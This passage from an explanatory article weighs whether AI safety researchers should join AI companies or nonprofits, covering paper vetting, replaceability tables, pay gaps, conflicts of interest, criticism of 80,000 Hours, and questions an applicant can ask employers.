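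Safety staff may also be unable to share what they find. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that the research most likely to go unfunded without a determined insider may also be the hardest to publish. Even without publishing, the insider can still make the company's own models safer.

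Many people with offers from AI companies could work at a nonprofit or a government institute instead. The table compares the combined output of an applicant and the company's runner-up. The applicant would produce 10 units of safety work a year at the company or 7 at a nonprofit, and the runner-up would produce 8 at the company or 6 at the nonprofit. Nobody besides these two is available for the nonprofit's job.

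| If the applicant takes one job, what happens to the other? | Applicant joins the company | Applicant joins the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| The runner-up takes it | 10 + 6 = 16 | 7 + 8 = 15 |
| The runner-up takes it only if it is the company's | 10 + 0 = 10 | 7 + 8 = 15 |
| It stays empty | 10 + 0 = 10 | 7 + 0 = 7 |

The nonprofit is the better choice only when the company can replace the applicant and the nonprofit can't. Companies' higher pay makes this more likely. OpenAI offers $325,000 in a 2026 *Opportunities Board* listing for a job modelling catastrophic risks, while GovAI offers less than half as much for its junior hiring job in Washington. 80,000 Hours notes that government institutes also struggle to match companies' pay. But a company's safety researcher costs donors nothing, which matters more when philanthropic money is short.

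Pay can also affect judgement. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. A reader asked why he would accept shares that could lose value if he found the model unsafe. He agreed this was a real conflict of interest but decided to take the shares for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security and his family. He said he might give them up later.

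### Critics of the advice

Some critics think 80,000 Hours is still too willing to send people to AI companies. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* accepts that a long article can set out the considerations fairly, but objects that a job board just sends people to the company. *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* complains that 80,000 Hours kept recommending Anthropic after the company moved from cautious internal research to selling models to Amazon and the military.

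*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against taking even safety jobs at AI companies. It says that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. This is a reason to doubt the value of the work, whoever does it, but it doesn't show that the researcher would achieve more elsewhere. One more person at a nonprofit may not improve the odds much either.

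80,000 Hours has become more focused on AI. In July 2026, it decided to stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). It also tells people already at AI companies that their influence "may disappear soon". Its examples of people who used their experience well include two who left OpenAI: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* report.

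### What to ask before accepting

An applicant can find out some of this from the employer.

| Question | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Who would you hire if I declined, and how soon? | Whether the work would happen without her |
| Is the number of safety posts fixed? | Whether she would enlarge the team or take another candidate's place |
| Which products depend on this team's work? | Whether the company has a commercial reason to fund it anyway |
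| How much of the promised computing power did the team get last year? | Whether the company supports the work in practice |
| Who can block a paper, and how often did that happen last year? | Whether other researchers would benefit from her findings |
| Could you move me to other work? | Whether a safety job might turn into a capabilities job |
| What could I say after leaving, and would I keep my shares? | Whether she could criticise the company freely |

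The question about other work matters because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles. The last question matters because, until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

Current staff may honestly give too favorable a picture of the company, since people who distrust it are less likely to work there. The applicant can check their answers by talking to former employees and looking at decisions that required the company to sacrifice something. She should also ask the nonprofit or government institute she would otherwise join whether it has another suitable candidate. If she does join the company, savings and friends outside the company will make it easier to leave if the job changes.
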